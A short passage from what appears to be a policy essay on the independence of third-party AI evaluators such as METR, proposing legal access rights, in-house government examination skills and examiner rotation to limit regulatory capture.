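METR refused payment from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure. But it used free computing from them, and it needs their goodwill to be invited back. External review under Anthropic's own scaling policy also depends on the company, which can change the policy. A legal right of access would solve most of these problems, provided the regulator has staff who know what to ask for.

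Government staff can lose their skills if private verifiers do all the interesting work. ARI would therefore have the staff carry out some examinations in every risk area and every phase, so that they can still check a verifier's results or take over if the market fails.

This remedy works against the one for capture, because rotation removes examiners just as they come to understand a developer's systems, and few people can replace them. A regulator could reduce the loss by moving examiners between developers every few years, with a few months of overlap so the new team can learn from the old one.
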